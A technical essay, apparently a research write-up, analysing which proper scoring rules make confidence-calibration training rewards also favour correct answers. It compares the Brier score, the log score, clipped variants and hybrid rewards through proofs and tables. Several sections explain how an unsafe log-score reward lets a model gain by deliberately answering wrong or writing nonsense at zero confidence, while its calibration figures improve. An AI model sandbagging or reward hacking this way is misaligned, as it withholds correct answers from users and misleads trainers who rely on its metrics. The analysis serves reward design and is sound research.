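This follows from the definition of "proper". When the true probability is p, the slope of the expected penalty with respect to the stated confidence q is p × S′(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S′(q, 0). Since q = p minimizes the expected penalty, the slope must be zero there:

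p × S′(p, 1) = −(1 − p) × S′(p, 0)

Dividing both sides by −p(1 − p) shows that −S′(p, 1)/(1 − p) and S′(p, 0)/p are equal, and we write ω(p) for their common value. Substituting ω back in gives a slope of (q − p) × ω(q) at any other report q. If ω were negative around some value p, and p were the true probability, the expected penalty would fall as the report moved away from p, so the rule would not be proper.

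The weight is 2 at every confidence for the Brier score. It is 1/(q(1 − q)) for the log score, which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues call this the Savage-Dawid representation and cite Gneiting and Raftery for it. Tan and colleagues trace a related result to the 1966 article by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, which Schervish generalised in 1989.

With the weight function in place, the expression in brackets becomes

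−p(1 − p) × ω(p) + (1 − p)p × ω(p) = 0

and only the first terms of the slope remain:

W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

The slope is never negative exactly when the lemma's condition holds, that is, when S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ. W then never decreases as p increases, so a more probable answer never has a lower reward than a less probable one. If the condition fails at some p, W decreases on an interval around that p, and the less probable of two answers in that interval has the higher reward.

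(The printed appendix omits the brackets in its definition of W, which flips the sign of one term, and loses the λ and a minus sign in the last line of the derivative. Its first line for the derivative and its stated condition both agree with the algebra here.)

### What the slope means

A right answer with confidence p earns λ − S(p, 1), and a wrong one earns −S(p, 0). The first reward minus the second is W′(p), so a slightly better chance of being right raises the expected reward whenever a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the honest confidence.

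With the Brier score and p = 0.2, RLCR gives a right answer 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and a wrong one −0.04, so the slope is 0.40. This matches the slope of p², which is 2p. Without the correctness reward, a right answer earns −0.64 and a wrong one still earns −0.04. The right answer then earns 0.60 less than the wrong one because the model's stated confidence was only 0.2.

Tan and colleagues derive the same formula, in which the slope is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, in a more general setting where the part of the reward given for correctness may depend on the stated confidence. A similar difference appears in Chan's drift model, where the slope of the expected score at the honest report is α times the difference between the two possible scores (the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't). A forecaster with some influence over the event thus has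 the same reason to push the event's probability up or down as a model has to pick a better or worse answer.

One direction of the lemma can also be proved without calculus, so the proof covers rules whose penalties have kinks or jumps, such as the zero-one score. Suppose a model can choose between an answer with a 25% chance of being right and one with a 50% chance. If it gives the first and states a confidence of 0.25, its expected reward is 0.0625. Switching to the second answer while still stating 0.25 raises the expected reward to 0.1875, because a right answer at that confidence earns 0.4375 and a wrong one −0.0625. Correcting the confidence to 0.5 raises it again, to 0.25. Switching answers doesn't lower the expected reward under any rule for which a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the old confidence, which is the condition in the lemma. Correcting the confidence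 doesn't lower it either, because the rule is proper.

Damani and colleagues state the lemma for two given answers, but the condition needs to hold "for every p" only if the ranking has to be right for every pair of answers that might come up. For a single pair, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if λ is 0.5 and S is the Brier score, then W(p) = p² − 0.5p. This violates the condition near p = 0, where the penalty difference is close to 1, yet an answer with a 90% chance of being right still earns more than one with a 70% chance (0.36 against 0.14).

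Tan and colleagues observe that a model can always lower its own success probability. If its best answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model can lower its chance to 35% by giving that answer half the time and gibberish the other half. It can reach any probability below its best one this way, so this demand is not excessive, even though most questions have only a few plausible answers.

Because W is convex, though, the expected reward for such mixtures is never greater than the larger of W(0) and the expected reward for the best answer. So the only alternative we need to compare with the best answer is one that is sure to be wrong. With λ = 0.5, a surely wrong answer earns 0, while a best answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.06 on average and one with a 70% chance earns 0.14. The model would therefore earn the most by writing nonsense for the first question and giving its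 best answer to the second.

Ties are also impossible if the rule is strictly proper and the condition in the lemma holds. Differentiating W′ gives the weight function, W″(p) = ω(p), so the slope of W never decreases as p rises, and under a strictly proper rule it strictly increases. The slope can then be zero only at p = 0, so a more probable answer always earns strictly more. For RLCR, the slope is 2p, which is zero only at p = 0.

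### From the Brier score to any bounded rule

The only fact the proof uses about the size of Brier penalties is that their difference, (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, never exceeds 1. Any other proper rule whose penalty difference has an upper limit can therefore replace the Brier score. Damani and colleagues state this in the first part of Corollary 1: if S is strictly proper and S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is bounded, there is a finite λ for which the reward λa − S(q, a) has both the calibration incentive and the correctness incentive.

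If all the penalties lie between a lowest value m and a highest value M, no two of them can differ by more than M − m, so λ = M − m is always large enough. Every bounded rule therefore has a finite λ that works, and for some rules a smaller value may be enough. λ also depends on the rule's scale. Multiplying the Brier score by ten multiplies the differences between its penalties by ten, so λ has to grow with them.

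The spherical score makes a good test because its formula looks nothing like the Brier score's. Its penalties run from −1 to 0, so λ = 1 should suffice. Write n for √(p² + (1 − p)²), the length that appears in its denominator. At confidence p, the penalty is −p/n for a right answer and −(1 − p)/n for a wrong one, and so

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) = (1 − 2p) / n

At p = 0 this equals 1. It is never larger, because the square of the denominator, 1 − 2p + 2p², exceeds the square of the numerator, 1 − 4p + 4p², by 2p(1 − p), which is never negative for p between 0 and 1. The condition therefore holds with λ = 1.

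The expected spherical penalty for an honest report is −n, which makes the best attainable reward λp + n.

| Success probability p | Penalty difference S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) | Spherical score alone: n | With λ = 1: p + n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.883 | 0.906 | 1.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.762 | 1.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.707 | 1.207 |
| 0.7 | −0.525 | 0.762 | 1.462 |
| 0.9 | −0.883 | 0.906 | 1.806 |
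| 1 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

The spherical score alone again gives the same expected reward to an answer that is certain to be wrong as to one that is certain to be right, and less to anything in between. Adding the correctness reward makes the expected reward rise steadily with the chance of being right, though very slowly at first. An answer with a 10% chance earns on average only about 0.006 more than one with no chance, a little over half the gain under RLCR.

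Boeken and colleagues propose a similar fix for their forecaster and decision-maker. They reward the forecaster with the decision-maker's gain from the action taken, plus a proper score scaled down until it cannot outweigh the difference in expected gain between any two actions. Choosing the scale requires knowing a minimum size for that difference. If their theorem were the only guarantee, a model choosing between answers with success probabilities of 0.60 and 0.58 would need a scoring rule shrunk to less than a fiftieth of its size.

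Lemma 2 does not require a minimum gap between the answers' chances of being right. In the general problem, an action's value and its predictability can be unrelated, so a slightly worse action might be far easier to predict. For an answer that is simply right or wrong, both depend only on p, its chance of being right, so two answers with nearly equal chances also have nearly equal penalties. If confidence is reported honestly, the expected Brier penalty is 0.2400 for an answer with a 0.60 chance of being right and 0.2436 for one with a 0.58 chance. These penalties differ by 0.0036, while the expected correctness rewards differ by 0.02.

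This argument fails if the penalty difference has no upper limit. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which exceeds any chosen λ once p is small enough.

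## How does the log score come to reward wrong answers?

Suppose a trainer replaces the Brier score in the RLCR reward with the log score and keeps λ = 1. A right answer given with confidence q then earns 1 + ln q, and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). Now suppose a model is asked when Tycho Brahe died and has a candidate year with a 50% chance of being right. If it gives that year with a confidence of 0.5, it earns 0.307 when the year is right and −0.693 when it is wrong, which averages −0.193. If it instead gives a year it knows is wrong, such as 2020, with a confidence of 0, it earns ln 1 = 0, which is more than the candidate year earns on average.

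The log score is proper, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right can't average more than the −0.193 it earns with an honest stated confidence of 50%.

### The reward at every success probability

With the log score and λ = 1, the best attainable reward is

W(p) = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The first term is the average correctness reward, and the other two sum to minus the entropy. At p = 0, p ln p counts as 0, its limit as p approaches 0. The table compares W with its Brier counterpart, p², and shows what right and wrong answers earn under the log score at stated confidence p.

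| Success probability p | Brier: p² | Log: W(p) | Log, if right: 1 + ln p | Log, if wrong: ln(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | minus infinity | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.149 | −1.996 | −0.051 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.300 | −0.609 | −0.223 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | −0.313 | −0.309 | −0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.193 | 0.307 | −0.693 |
| 0.65 | 0.423 | 0.003 | 0.569 | −1.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.575 | 0.895 | −2.303 |

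The values in the Brier column increase with p. Those in the log column fall until about p = 0.27, then rise, returning to zero just before p = 0.65. The log column therefore ranks many pairs of answers in the wrong order. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than one with a 20% or even a 50% chance. The order is correct among answers that are likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues plot both curves in an appendix and say the dip occurs because the calibration term can outweigh the correctness bonus. Moving from p = 0 to p = 0.2 adds 0.2 to the average correctness reward, but it also adds 0.5 to the average log penalty, because the model can no longer predict the outcome with certainty.

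### The two thresholds

The curve has its lowest point where its slope is zero. For the log score, the slope formula from Lemma 2 becomes

W′(p) = 1 − ln((1 − p)/p)

This is zero when (1 − p)/p = e, so p = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269. Below that point, a model that reports its honest confidence earns less for a right answer than for a wrong one. For example, a model that answers with a year that has a 0.2 chance of being right, and reports 0.2 as its confidence, gets −0.609 if the year is right and −0.223 if it is wrong. Making its answer slightly more likely to be right therefore lowers its expected reward.

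The other threshold is the point where an honest attempt starts to earn more than a sure failure. A sure failure earns 0, so the attempt's W must be positive, which means p must exceed the entropy. No simple formula gives this threshold, but Tan and colleagues calculate it as about 0.648.

When the model's chance of being right is between 0.269 and 0.648, its incentive depends on which alternatives it considers. Raising that chance from 40% to 45% improves its expected reward from −0.273 to −0.238, but failing on purpose improves it to 0. A trainer who looked only at small changes would conclude that the reward was working in this range, even though failing on purpose is still the best strategy.

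Deliberate failure works even if the answer has a small chance of being marked correct. Nonsense with a one in a thousand chance of matching the reference answer, given with a confidence of 0.001, earns about −0.007 on average, still far more than the honest attempt at 50%. Declining to answer also works if the program that checks answers counts a refusal as wrong.

### Raising the correctness reward

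An obvious remedy is to pay more for right answers. For a general λ, the slope is

W′(p) = λ − ln((1 − p)/p)

and the lowest point moves to p = 1/(1 + e^λ). Both thresholds fall as λ grows.

| Correctness reward λ | W falls until p reaches | An attempt beats sure failure above | Lowest value of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.648 | −0.313 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.31 | −0.127 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.018 | −0.0067 |
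| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00012 | −0.000045 |

Tan and colleagues get the same turning points by fixing the correctness reward at 1 and multiplying the log score by a factor k. This gives the same incentives as an unscaled log score with λ = 1/k, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change which answer is best.

Once λ is large, adding 1 to it divides both thresholds by about 2.7, but they never reach zero. Even with λ = 10, a model with a one in ten thousand chance of solving a problem earns slightly more by failing on purpose.

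No finite λ removes the region. The average correctness reward grows with p at the constant rate λ, but the entropy grows at the rate ln((1 − p)/p), which exceeds any finite λ once p is close enough to 0. That rate is about 4.6 at p = 0.01, 6.9 at p = 0.001 and 13.8 at p = 0.000001.

Damani and colleagues state the general result as the second part of Corollary 1. If the penalty difference S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is unbounded, then for any finite λ there may be a pair of answers in which the one more likely to be right has the lower best attainable reward. Whether such a pair exists depends on which answers the model can give. If every available answer had at least a 70% chance of being right, the log score with λ = 1 would rank them all correctly.

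"Unbounded" in the corollary must mean that the difference has no upper limit. For the log score, the difference also has no lower limit, since ln((1 − p)/p) falls towards minus infinity as p approaches 1. This is harmless, because a negative difference means that a wrong answer has the larger penalty, which adds to the incentive to be right.

The slope of W never decreases as p rises, so if it is negative at some p, it is also negative at every smaller p. When the reward misranks answers, it therefore starts with the model's worst ones, those with the lowest p.

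A large λ makes the region less important. The most a model can gain by failing on purpose is the depth of the dip, ln(1 + e^(−λ)). With λ = 5, this is 0.0067, while a confident right answer gets a reward of almost 5. Tan and colleagues think confidence reward hacking is unlikely in practice once k is below about 0.1, which corresponds to λ above 10. A trainer can also clip the log score to limit the size of its penalties.

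### How a model lowers its own chances

The comparison between a 5% answer and a 50% answer applies even when a model that can produce the second has no 5% answer to hand. As Tan and colleagues observed, the model can make one by randomly choosing between its best answer and gibberish. To lower its chance of being right from c to p, it gives its best answer with probability p/c and gibberish otherwise.

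With c = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the model makes a real attempt one time in ten and always states a confidence of 0.05. Its expected reward rises from −0.193 to −0.149.

The model can do better still if it states its confidence after writing its answer, as in RLCR training, because it can then tell its real attempts from its gibberish. If it states 0.5 for the attempts and 0 for the gibberish, it earns −0.193 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of about −0.019. All of the remaining loss comes from the real attempts, so replacing those with gibberish too raises the average to 0.

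In a set of questions of varying difficulty, the model would apply this strategy selectively. Consider 100 questions of which 40 have a best answer with a 90% chance of being right, 30 have one with a 50% chance and 30 have one with a 20% chance. An honest model attempts all of them. A model that maximizes the log-score reward with λ = 1 attempts only the first 40 and answers the other 60 with nonsense at a confidence of 0. If the answers turn out right exactly as often as expected, the results are:

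| | Attempts all 100 | Attempts only the easiest 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 36% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.159 | 0.036 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Average reward, log score with λ = 1 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Average reward, RLCR | 0.411 | 0.324 |

The log-score reward almost triples when the model abandons the harder questions, while the RLCR reward falls. Every measure of confidence in the table is as good or better for the model that abandons those questions. Its AUROC rises because right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones when most of the wrong ones are deliberate. This model gets 21 fewer questions right, but a trainer who judged the two models by their calibration figures would choose it.

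Accuracy can also be a poor warning sign. Tan and colleagues point out that a model may give up correct answers on only some questions while it improves on the rest. If overall accuracy still rises during training, the trainer may never notice that the reward is faulty.

This reward is the same for "I don't know" and for a false date, provided the confidence is 0 and the checker marks both wrong. It therefore doesn't specifically encourage abstaining, even on hard questions where that would be desirable. Tan and colleagues accept that abstaining can be more responsible than speculating, and a doctor might well prefer "I don't know" to a diagnosis with an even chance of being wrong. With λ = 1, the shape of the log score also sets the cut-off at 65%, regardless of how serious an error would be for the person asking.

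A model that gives up early may also never learn to do better. Damani and colleagues raise this concern about a different reward, which gives a fixed score for an explicit abstention. A model that learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them, and then it can't discover which lines of reasoning succeed. The same reasoning applies to deliberate failure under the log score, because the threshold of 0.648 applies to the model's current chance of being right, not the chance it might have after more training.

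The proof doesn't settle whether a model will find this strategy in training. With the log-score reward, Damani and colleagues saw it happen in a small artificial prediction task but not in a more realistic question-answering run.

### The confidence stays honest

The stated confidence is still honest, because Lemma 1 holds. A user who sees a confidence of 0 next to "last Tuesday" knows not to trust the date.

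The model loses its incentive to give the best answer it can. Recalibrating the numbers afterwards could repair dishonest confidence, but it can't repair a deliberately wrong answer, because the stated confidence is already correct and the better answer was never written down.

The failure therefore occurs only when the model can choose its answer. The counterexample does not apply to the log-score training of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, where the answer was already fixed.

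### Which penalty does the harm

*Beyond Binary Rewards* attributes the problem to the log score being unbounded, and later accounts have repeated this without saying which of its penalties is responsible. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), log loss is unbounded, so a model could reduce its calibration penalty by giving wrong answers with near-zero confidence, and the bounded Brier score prevents this. But answering wrong on purpose reduces the Brier penalty too. RLCR avoids the problem because the model loses more in correctness reward than it saves in penalties.

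An honest model loses little on average from the log score's penalty for confident errors, even though that penalty goes to infinity as the stated confidence approaches 1. The risk of this penalty therefore does not explain why the model gives up on committing to an answer. An honest model commits to an answer with a confidence of 0.99 only when it is right 99% of the time. It then incurs a penalty of 4.605 on one answer in a hundred, which averages 0.046 per answer, while its correctness reward averages 0.99.

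At the other end of the scale, a model with a 1% chance of being right states a confidence of 0.01. One answer in a hundred is right, and the penalty for it is again 4.605, which lowers the average reward by the same 0.046. The correctness reward more than offsets this loss at the high end, but here it averages only 0.01, which is too small.

One can separate the two kinds of penalty exactly by asking how large λ has to be for an honest attempt to earn more than a sure failure. The average correctness reward λp has to exceed the entropy. Dividing by p gives

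λ > −ln p − ((1 − p)/p) × ln(1 − p)

The first term on the right comes from the penalty for being right at confidence p, and the second from the penalty for being wrong. At p = 0.5, each contributes 0.693, so λ must exceed 1.386. At p = 0.9, the contributions are 0.105 and 0.256. At p = 0.01, they are 4.605 and 0.995.

The second term, which comes from the penalties for wrong answers, never exceeds 1. These penalties make attempts less attractive, and at p = 0.5 they account for half of the correctness reward required, but a trainer can always offset them with a moderate increase in λ. Their contribution falls to zero as p approaches 1, even though the penalty for an error becomes infinite, because errors become rare faster than the penalty grows. The first term has no upper limit as p approaches 0, and this is the only reason that no finite λ is enough.

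A heavier penalty for being wrong at confidence p strengthens the incentive to find an answer that is more likely to be right, because the penalty for a wrong answer, S(p, 0), has a plus sign in the slope formula W′(p) = λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0). One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues test has an unlimited penalty for confident errors, and they prove that it still favours the answer most likely to be right.

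## Which scoring rules keep the guarantee, and how large must the correctness reward be?

The log score fails because of its penalty for being right after stating a confidence near 0. The same end of the scale decides the matter for every other proper rule. Lemma 2 compares the correctness reward λ with S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) at every p from 0 to 1, but a trainer only has to check the lowest confidence. In terms of the weight function ω from the proof of that lemma, the difference changes at the rate

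S′(p, 1) − S′(p, 0) = −(1 − p)ω(p) − pω(p) = −ω(p)

Since ω is never negative, the difference never rises as p rises, so it is largest as p falls to 0. Call its limit there L. A reward built on a proper rule ranks every pair of answers correctly exactly when

λ ≥ L

L is the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one when the model's stated confidence is close to zero. It is 1 − 0 = 1 for the Brier score, 0 − (−1) = 1 for the spherical score, and infinite for the log score. L doesn't depend on the penalty for a wrong answer given with high confidence.

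Boundedness is therefore a convenient sufficient condition, since it keeps L finite. But some unbounded rules also keep the guarantee, and a trainer who knows only that a rule is bounded can't tell whether a particular λ is large enough.

### A bounded rule that fails and an unbounded rule that passes

Take twice the Brier score and leave λ at 1. The penalties run from 0 to 2, and the rule is still strictly proper. But L is now 2, and the best attainable reward is

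W(p) = p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

This is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5, while a sure failure earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving up on every question where its best answer is less than 50% likely to be correct.

The mistake is easy to make, because Brier's original formula gives twice the modern score. A trainer who copied it and kept λ = 1 would have an unsafe reward.

Tan and colleagues treat the general case, in which λ is 1 and the trainer multiplies the Brier score by k. The reward is safe, meaning it has both the calibration and correctness incentives, if k is positive and at most 1. For larger k, W falls as p rises to (k − 1)/(2k), and an honest attempt beats a sure failure only when p is above (k − 1)/k. Even k = 1.1 makes deliberate failure the better choice on questions where the model has less than a 9% chance of being correct, and with k = 10 the cut-off is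 90%. Unlike the log score's problem, this one can be fixed completely, by raising λ from 1 to k.

The unbounded rule that keeps the guarantee comes from *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to evaluate the confidence that models state in answers they have already given. Tan and colleagues use it as a training reward and call it the Brier-log hybrid. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). A wrong answer earns −3.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and −5.9 at 0.999, and the score has no lower limit.

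The expected reward is q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is (p − q)/(1 − q), which is positive below p and negative above it, so honesty is best. With honest confidence the reward becomes

W(p) = p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and its slope, −ln(1 − p), is never negative. A more probable answer always earns more.

| Success probability p | Twice Brier, λ = 1: 2p² − p | RLCR: p² | Hybrid: p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |
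|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.153 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.339 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hybrid is named for its behavior at low and high confidence. When p is small, its W is close to p²/2, half of RLCR's W. At high confidence, its reward for an error follows the log score, apart from the added q.

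Exchanging the roles of right and wrong in the hybrid shows how much depends on which answers can receive the unlimited penalty. Under the new rule, the penalty is q for a wrong answer and q − 1 − ln q for a right one. The rule is still proper and has the same set of penalty sizes, but the unlimited penalty now applies to right answers given with low confidence. L is infinite, W(p) = λp + p ln p, and an honest attempt scores worse on average than a sure failure whenever p is below e^(−λ). With λ = 1, that threshold is about 37%, and no finite λ removes the problem.

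### Separate rewards for right and wrong answers

The hybrid doesn't look like a correctness reward minus a scoring rule, since neither of its two formulas contains a fixed payment. Tan and colleagues drop that form altogether. They let a right answer earn f(q) and a wrong one g(q), where f and g are any two functions with continuous slopes, and ask which pairs are safe. Their Theorem 1 gives three conditions, stated here with ω in place of their function h, which is −ω:

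1. The slopes have a common weight: f′(q) = (1 − q)ω(q) and g′(q) = −qω(q).
2. The weight ω(q) is never negative.
3. As q falls to 0, the limit of f(q) is at least the limit of g(q).

A pair is safe in the weak sense, which allows ties, if and only if it meets all three conditions. If ω is also positive at every confidence strictly between 0 and 1, the true probability is the only best report, and a more probable answer always earns strictly more.

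The proof reuses the algebra behind Lemma 2, with f and g in place of the penalties. As in Lemma 2, honesty can be best at every p only if the first two conditions hold. These conditions are also sufficient, because the slope of the expected reward at a report q is then (p − q)ω(q), which is never negative for q < p and never positive for q > p.

The remaining question is the choice of answer, which depends on the slope of W, f(p) − g(p). The first two conditions ensure that f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows, so the slope is smallest at zero confidence. W therefore never decreases as long as f(0) − g(0) is not negative.

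The third condition gives a quick check for any proper reward. We compare what a model earns for a right answer with what it earns for a wrong one when its stated confidence is close to 0.

| Reward | Right, at confidence near 0 | Wrong, at confidence near 0 | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 1 | 0 | yes, but with ties |
| RLCR | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Twice Brier, λ = 1 | −1 | 0 | no |
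| Log score, λ = 1 | minus infinity | 0 | no |

RLCR passes with nothing to spare. Any λ below 1 would make it unsafe.

Tan and colleagues present their result as a generalisation of the theorem of Damani and colleagues, because the reward for correctness may now vary with confidence. The gain in generality is smaller than it sounds, because any f and g can be written in the earlier form, λa − S(q, a), by choosing any λ and setting S(q, 1) = λ − f(q) and S(q, 0) = −g(q). The hybrid, for instance, has λ = 1 with penalties of 1 − q for a right answer and −q − ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It can equally be written with λ = 0 by changing the penalty for a right answer to −q, in which case L is 0 too. So λ is meaningful only in comparison with the L of the scoring rule used with it. The theorem does add to Lemma 2 by reducing it to a single check at zero confidence.

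Tan and colleagues' definition of a safe reward also includes a property that Damani and colleagues don't mention. A right answer should earn more when the model is more confident, and a wrong answer less. Tan and colleagues show that every proper rule already has this property, at least in a weak form.

### Clipping the log score

A trainer who wants the log score for its sharpness near 0 and 1 can limit the confidence to the range from ε to 1 − ε before scoring it. Every penalty then lies between −ln(1 − ε) and −ln ε, and L becomes finite:

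L = −ln ε + ln(1 − ε) = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

| Lowest confidence ε | Smallest safe λ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 |

The required λ rises slowly, by 2.3 each time ε is divided by ten. With the clip at 0.001 that Bani-Harouni and colleagues used, λ would have to be 6.9 if their model could also choose its answers. Only the lower limit matters for the correctness incentive. The upper limit just prevents infinite penalties during training.

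Tan and colleagues trace the idea to the "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in the 1966 article by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the model picks one of 101 confidence values, the lowest of which is 1/202. They multiply the log score by 1/ln 202, which is equivalent to λ = 5.308, just above the minimum of 5.303 for these values.

With clipping, the rule is no longer strictly proper, and W is flat from 0 to ε at the smallest safe λ. If ε = 0.01, an answer with a 0.5% chance of being right earns the same expected reward as one that is certain to be wrong, so the model has no reason to attempt the question. A somewhat larger λ restores the incentive.

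A large λ also weakens the incentive to be honest in the middle of the range. Reporting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 adds 0.154 to the expected log penalty, compared with 0.04 under RLCR's Brier score, but a right answer now earns 4.6 with ε = 0.01, or 6.9 with ε = 0.001, instead of 1. Per unit of correctness reward, the added penalty is 0.033 with ε = 0.01 and 0.022 with ε = 0.001, both less than under RLCR. The log score still penalizes exaggeration more than RLCR near the ends of the range. Reporting 99.9% when the truth is 99% adds about 25 times the RLCR penalty, even after dividing by the correctness reward of 6.9.

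### Averaging over abstention thresholds

The same family of rewards also answers a different question, which is when a model should decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, describe a scheme that gives a right answer 1 point and a refusal 0, and deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The threshold t sets how sure the model ought to be before it answers. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the model should decline, while one with an 80% chance earns 0.2. In general an attempt earns

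p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t.

Now let the model always answer and state a confidence q. Imagine a crowd of users with different thresholds, each of whom accepts the answer if q is at least t and otherwise treats it as a refusal. Give the users with threshold t the weight w(t) and add up their scores:

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt

g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

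Both incentives are easy to derive. If the confidence is honest, every user accepts the answer exactly when accepting it raises the expected score, so no other report can do better. Each user's expected score is then the larger of 0 and (p − t)/(1 − t), which never falls as p rises. A deliberate failure stated with zero confidence earns 0 from every user, and an honest attempt never earns less on average.

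| Weight on threshold t | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Resulting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | q + ln(1 − q) | Brier-log hybrid |
| 2(1 − t) | 2q − q² | −q² | RLCR |
| 1/t, for t between ε and 1 − ε | ln q − ln ε | ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − ε) | clipped log score |

In the last row, q is the confidence after clipping. Without the lower limit ε, the weights 1/t would add up to infinity. On this reading, the log score fails because it puts too much weight on users who would accept almost any answer.

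The first row shows how Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues derived their measure. They prove that, for p below 1, only the honest report optimizes it. The other two rows come from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Wu, Liu and colleagues wanted a training reward. They first put the threshold in the prompt, then switched to averaging after the trained model's refusals hardly changed with the threshold.

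Both groups say that they average uniformly over thresholds, yet one gets the hybrid and the other gets RLCR. The results differ because Wu, Liu and colleagues rescale the scores to keep them bounded, giving 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error. This is the same as multiplying the original three scores by 2(1 − t) and then adding 2t − 1 to each. The added amount is the same whatever the model does, so only the factor matters. A uniform average of the rescaled scores is therefore equivalent to an average of the original scores with weights 2(1 − t).

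Their second choice puts most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, with a density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) between ε and 1 − ε. After the rescaling, the weights are proportional to 1/t. They call the result a cross-entropy style reward. Up to a constant and a change of scale, it is the clipped log score with λ equal to ln((1 − ε)/ε), the smallest safe value.

Wu, Liu and colleagues see an advantage in not having to tune the balance between correctness and calibration by hand. Averaging over any distribution of thresholds gives λ = L, because f and g both start at 0. But the trainer still has to choose that distribution, and λ = L isn't always the best value.

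Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is such an average plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the constant for right answers at least as large. They add that Shuford, Albert and Massengill gave almost the same integrals in 1966 for proper rules in general. RLVR is the case with no threshold weights and a constant of 1 for right answers.

Setting λ above L adds a fixed extra reward for right answers, which makes hard questions more attractive. If RLCR used λ = 2 instead of 1, W(p) would be p + p², and raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would add 0.11 to the expected reward instead of 0.01. The drawback, as with clipping, is that the penalty for every misreport shrinks relative to the reward for a right answer, in this case by half.

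Some trainers may instead want a model that declines when it is too unsure. They can get one by deliberately setting λ below L. With the Brier score and λ between 0 and 1, W(p) = λp − p(1 − p), so an honest attempt beats a refusal stated with zero confidence when p is above 1 − λ. A trainer who wants the model to decline when p is below 30% would set λ = 0.7.

Tan and colleagues give a general recipe for setting a desired cut-off c, which subtracts f(c) from the reward for right answers and g(c) from the reward for wrong ones. The recipe makes c the point where W stops falling, not the point where an attempt starts to earn more than a refusal. Applied to RLCR with c = 0.3, it gives W(p) = (p − 0.3)². If the checker treats a refusal as a wrong answer, a refusal with zero confidence earns 0.09, and an honest attempt earns more only when p is above 0.6. A trainer who expected refusals below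 30% would then get them up to 60%.

### How safe rules treat over- and underconfidence

Choosing among safe rewards means deciding how heavily to penalize each kind of misreport. If the reward is scaled so that a wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0 and a right answer with full confidence gets 1, the weights w(t) of a safe reward add up to at most 1. A trainer can spread this one unit of weight over the thresholds t, and whatever is left over becomes a fixed reward for being right.

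A misreport hurts only the users whose decision it changes. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model reports 0.9, a user with a threshold of 0.8 accepts an answer they should have refused, and loses (0.8 − 0.7)/0.2 = 0.5 on average. If the model instead reports 0.5, a user with a threshold of 0.6 refuses an answer that would have gained them (0.7 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.25 on average. The hybrid gives both users equal weight, so exaggeration leads to the larger loss. RLCR gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.8, which makes the weighted losses equal.

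Reporting q when the true probability is p loses an expected reward equal to the integral of (t − p)ω(t) from p to q. If ω is constant, as in the Brier score, overstating and understating confidence by the same amount lose the same expected reward. If ω rises with confidence, overstating loses more, and the reverse holds if ω falls. Tan and colleagues prove this and build two families of safe rewards on it. Underconfidence-k has a weight ω proportional to 1/(1 − q + 1/k), which rises with q, and Overconfidence-k has one proportional to 1/(q + 1/k), which falls. Each family is named after the error it penalizes less.

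| Reward, when p = 0.7 | Cost of reporting 0.9 | Cost of reporting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |
| Clipped log score, ε = 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.018 |

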